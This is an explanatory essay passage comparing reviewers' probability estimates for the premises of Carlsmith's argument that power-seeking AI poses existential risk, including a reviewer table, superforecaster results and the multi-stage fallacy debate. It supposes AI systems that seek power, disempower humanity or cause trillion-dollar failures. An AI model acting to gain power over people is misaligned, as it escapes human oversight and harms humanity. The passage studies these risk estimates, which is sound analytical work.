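An estimate of the total risk can rise even if nobody learns anything new about alignment. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. When they pass that point and see no sign, their estimate rises to 10 percent, although they know no more about the size of the waterfall.

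Levinstein's estimate works in the same way. If Timelines and Incentives both proved true, he would drop their probabilities from the calculation and multiply the other four:

- Levinstein: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 ≈ 23 percent.
- Carlsmith's original figures: 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10 percent.

AI has become far more capable since the two men gave their figures, which makes Timelines more likely, but different kinds of progress are evidence for different parts of the premise. When an AI system proves a major theorem, it shows ability in scientific research, one of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. That does not show strategic awareness, because a program can search for proofs without any model of what power over people would bring. When AI models fall short of an employer's standard for its own staff, that is evidence against advanced capability in that kind of work. But an APS system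 does not have to be good at every job, and the premise's deadline is 2070.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. This counts only slightly against Timelines, because a system could be an APS system and still be unable to take over.

Evidence on the Incentives premise has to come from what people choose to build and buy. In his 2023 essay, Carlsmith mentioned Auto-GPT, which turned a language model into an agent that set itself tasks, and Chaos-GPT, a version with destructive goals. He also quoted Microsoft's chief executive as saying that "the race starts today." These early agents were far from advanced, but they showed that people wanted AI agents and that some would build them without much caution. That makes Levinstein's 35 percent doubt harder to defend,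 but it does not settle the premise, because the most valuable work might still go to systems that lack strategic awareness.

The figures of 23 and 10 percent also assume that the later probabilities stay the same, but these could change depending on, for example, when AGI arrives. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith asked Nate Soares, another reviewer, how his numbers would change if AGI arrived after 2070, and Soares replied that he would give humanity much better odds. By the same reasoning, an early arrival is more dangerous, because researchers have less time to learn how to align the systems. Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem. An early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 in which a disaster could happen.

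Stronger incentives could raise the later probabilities too. In an appendix, Carlsmith left Incentives out of a shorter version of his argument and lowered Alignment Difficulty from 40 to 35 percent to compensate. He reasoned that if there is little demand for APS systems, fewer misaligned ones will look worth deploying. His figures imply that Alignment Difficulty would be only about 15 percent likely without strong incentives, since 0.8 × 40 percent plus 0.2 × 15 percent is 35 percent. Evidence of an unusually strong race to build such systems might therefore push Alignment Difficulty above 40 percent.

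Experience could also lower these probabilities. If capable agents worked in the economy for years, and developers found and fixed their attempts to gain power, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures would both look less likely. If Levinstein then cut his probability for Alignment Difficulty to 40 percent, his estimate assuming the first two premises are true would fall from 23 percent to about 14 percent. If he instead raised it to 80 percent after a series of failures, the estimate would rise to about 29 percent.

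## How does his review compare with the others?

Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their answers. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002 percent (one in five million) to more than 77 percent. Levinstein's 12 percent is the fourth highest, and the median is a little under 3 percent. The figures below come from the table Carlsmith published with the reviews, except Soares's six premise probabilities, which come from his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. A dash means the reviewer gave no figure.

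| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
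| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

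The five reviewers with the highest totals are the only ones who gave every premise at least 50 percent. Everyone else gave at least one premise 40 percent or less. Levinstein's total is near the top because he gave no premise less than 50 percent, not because he was unusually worried about any single step. His 50 percent for Disempowerment is close to the middle of the group.

### How Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers

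Open Philanthropy invited some reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed disagreements with the report, in one direction or the other, and wanted to hear the best objections. It invited others because it wanted to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It also told the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, that its members were welcome to contribute. It did not prioritize mainstream machine learning researchers, though the two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

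This is a sensible way to collect objections, but it doesn't measure expert opinion well. If an organization invites known optimists and known pessimists, their answers will vary widely whatever most experts think, and the median will depend on how many of each it invited. Levinstein's rank therefore doesn't show that he is more worried than most experts.

None of Levinstein's six figures matched Carlsmith's, but at least one other reviewer borrowed some of Carlsmith's. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner wrote that he would "accept" Carlsmith's figures for Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures, and that Carlsmith's 80 percent for Incentives seemed right to him. Three other reviewers also gave Incentives exactly 80 percent.

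### Reviewers who were more worried

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both work on AI forecasting, differ from Levinstein mainly on the Incentives and Disempowerment premises. If Levinstein had used Kokotajlo's figures for those two and kept his own for the rest, the product of his probabilities would have been 30 percent. With Lifland's figures, it would have been 25 percent.

Kokotajlo's high figure for Disempowerment reflects his doubts about "warning shots", accidents bad enough to make people change course but not irreversible. He thought much of the optimism about AI depends on such accidents, and that there are many ways a suitable one could fail to happen. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, was even more pessimistic. He thought few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing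 everyone, so a warning shot might never come. If one did, he expected people to fail to act on it. He argued that the COVID-19 pandemic was a $10 trillion warning about biological risks, and that governments still would not stop gain-of-function research.

Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but he also pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He imagined a rogue AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and expected research bans and intense international coordination to follow. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might change minds, but thought it too specific an outcome to be likely. Levinstein gave humanity a 50 percent chance of recovering after large failures, which requires more faith in warnings than Soares or Kokotajlo had.

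Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, put the overall risk at 9 percent. His probabilities for the first four premises multiply to a 14 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure, against Levinstein's 25 percent. But he gave a 63 percent chance that such a failure would end in existential catastrophe, against Levinstein's 45 percent. Although their totals are similar, these estimates imply a disagreement about whether it is more useful to prevent the first disasters or to prepare to recover from them.

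### The other philosophers

Three other academic philosophers reviewed the report, and all of them gave lower overall estimates than Levinstein. Christian Tarsney differed from him most on High-Impact Failures, because Tarsney was more optimistic that people would avoid them. That difference alone would halve Levinstein's overall estimate. Tarsney was also less sure that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, since he found it plausible that in such scenarios people should have given the AI systems power but had not.

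David Wallace differs from Levinstein mainly on Timelines, to which he gave 10 percent. He suspected that nobody will know how to build APS systems without understanding a good deal about AI goals and motivations, and he doubted that anyone would teach an AI system its goals through anything as crude as training data. His other answers imply a 17 percent risk once APS systems are feasible, slightly above Levinstein's 15 percent. He left Catastrophe blank, and using Levinstein's 90 percent for it lowers his figure to about 15 percent too. Their sixfold disagreement is therefore almost entirely about when APS systems will arrive, and progress in AI capabilities would remove much of it.

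Progress would not do the same for David Thorstad, who agreed with Levinstein on Timelines. Thorstad gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1 percent and Disempowerment 0.5 percent. Substituting Levinstein's figures for those two premises would raise Thorstad's total from one in five million to 1.4 percent. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the subject of his 2026 paper, and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. But a figure of 0.1 percent requires great confidence that alignment will not be much harder than misalignment, and finding the case for the opposite claim weak is not enough to justify that confidence.

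### Competition, exploding pants and feedback

Aschenbrenner shared Levinstein's interest in the balance of power, yet his total was 0.5 percent. His main example of a misaligned agent kept in check by others was China, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. This argument helps explain his 20 percent for Disempowerment, but two other disagreements contribute about as much to his low total. He gave Timelines 25 percent because he thought the long-range planning an APS system needs would be much harder to build than a human-level language model. He calculated that his total would have been about 1.3 percent with Carlsmith's Timelines figure.

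He also gave Catastrophe only 50 percent. He reasoned that if people let an AI system take over, it would probably be because its goals were only slightly wrong. For instance, a system that maximized gross domestic product might neglect opera, an outcome he compared to a victory for a political party one dislikes. Carlsmith answered that most disempowerment would happen because people couldn't stop it, and that even a good measure of welfare may stop tracking welfare once a powerful system maximizes it. Levinstein gave Catastrophe 90 percent, which is much closer to Carlsmith's estimate.

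Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that his most important disagreement was about Alignment Difficulty. He observed that you could easily make pants explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but that no sensible way of making pants would cause them to explode by accident. He thought it an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like exploding pants or a plane crash. Carlsmith liked the example and agreed that things would look much better if power-seeking were not a natural way for these systems to fail.

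Both anonymous reviewers expected people to learn from early problems. The software engineer gave High-Impact Failures 10 percent, largely for this reason, but was more worried than Levinstein about Timelines, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. If the engineer had given High-Impact Failures Levinstein's 80 percent, the product of the engineer's probabilities would have been 18 percent. The computer scientist expected warnings to come from people misusing AI, and thought permanent disempowerment extremely unlikely. Carlsmith noted that this reviewer may have misread the final premise.

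### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters to review the same report. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, started the project in 2022. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the project with a $231,000 contract. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, where others added forecasts. They made their final changes in May 2023.

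Carlsmith reported the results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The median forecasts were 80 percent for Timelines, 90 for Incentives, 58 for Alignment Difficulty, 25 for High-Impact Failures, 5 for Disempowerment and 40 for Catastrophe. The median overall forecast was 1 percent. Multiplying the six medians gives only about 0.2 percent, but a group's median overall forecast does not have to equal the product of its medians for each premise.

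The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Levinstein for Timelines and Incentives and a slightly lower one for Alignment Difficulty. Multiplying the probabilities for those three premises gives 42 percent for them and 32 percent for him. Multiplying the last three gives 0.5 percent for them and 36 percent for him. So they mostly accepted that people will want APS systems and find them hard to align, but disagreed with him about what would follow. The largest gap is on Disempowerment, where their probability is a tenth of his. Levinstein wanted the report to say more about aligned AI systems and human advantages, and a reader who gave those considerations more weight than he did would move toward the superforecasters' estimates.

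They also answered questions with a longer deadline, putting the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40 percent. If it arrives by then, they gave a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of it. Multiplying these figures gives 2.4 percent. The 40 percent looks odd beside the 80 percent for APS systems, and Carlsmith was unsure whether the different definitions justified so large a gap.

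Carlsmith lowered his confidence in his own view only slightly. He did not find the arguments in the written reviews persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He was particularly reluctant to defer on Catastrophe because he considered it largely a question of ethics. His reluctance is reasonable, but it explains little of the disagreement, since replacing the superforecasters' 40 percent with his 95 percent would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

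Carlsmith accepted that the lower forecasts should make him somewhat less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried. He compared himself to experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate exercise, who still disagreed with superforecasters after arguing with them. A participant in that tournament replied to his post that their group had barely argued. If that was typical, the tournament is weak evidence about whether argument changes people's minds.

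### The multi-stage fallacy

Some reviewers thought that a six-step argument would produce low estimates almost regardless of the evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was Donald Trump, who won the Republican presidential nomination after the statistician Nate Silver, in an August 2015 article, listed six stages he had to survive to win it and gave him a 2 percent chance.

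A low forecast in 2015 may still have been reasonable. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the idea, Silver's more likely mistake was giving Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each of the last two stages. If Trump survived the first four, he would be a much stronger candidate than Silver expected. Yudkowsky's explanation, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that people struggle to change their beliefs enough when they only imagine the earlier stages happening.

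Soares added that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50 percent. With n steps, their final estimate is then about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. His own estimate also fell with more steps, from 77 percent with a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument to 69 percent with the six-step version.

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44 percent, but he gave 65 percent overall, partly to correct for this effect. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4 percent. He later commented on Carlsmith's post that this surprised him, since he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent, and that the number of steps might have lowered his answer. He had also found it hard to judge High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment separately, and would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly.

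Carlsmith replied to Soares that some conclusions require several things to happen, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the case for AI risk needs at least three separate claims: that advanced AI will arrive, that alignment is a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it. In a comment on his *Draft report*, he added that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things it depends on. Kaufman similarly defends multi-step estimates because they force a forecaster to think through each step.

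Soares and Lifland objected to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to break into steps. Soares offered an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three hold. Lifland compared the problem to a board game in which players should think about how to reach a winning position. He argued that asking whether particular systems will cause a disaster makes it easy to forget that every developer has to avoid causing one. Carlsmith agreed that this mattered, but thought that a full account of winning would bring in too many other risks, such as human misuse of AI.

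Levinstein's 12 percent is very close to his product of 11.4, so he made no large correction like Kokotajlo's. That doesn't show that his premises were free of the bias, because he may have just rounded the product, and then the two figures would agree however low his probabilities for the premises were. A better test would compare the product with an estimate he had made before multiplying. Good Judgment's questionnaire asked superforecasters whether their product differed from their direct estimate, but the original form had no such question. If each of Levinstein's five conditional probabilities was only 5 points too low, his product should have been about 16 percent.
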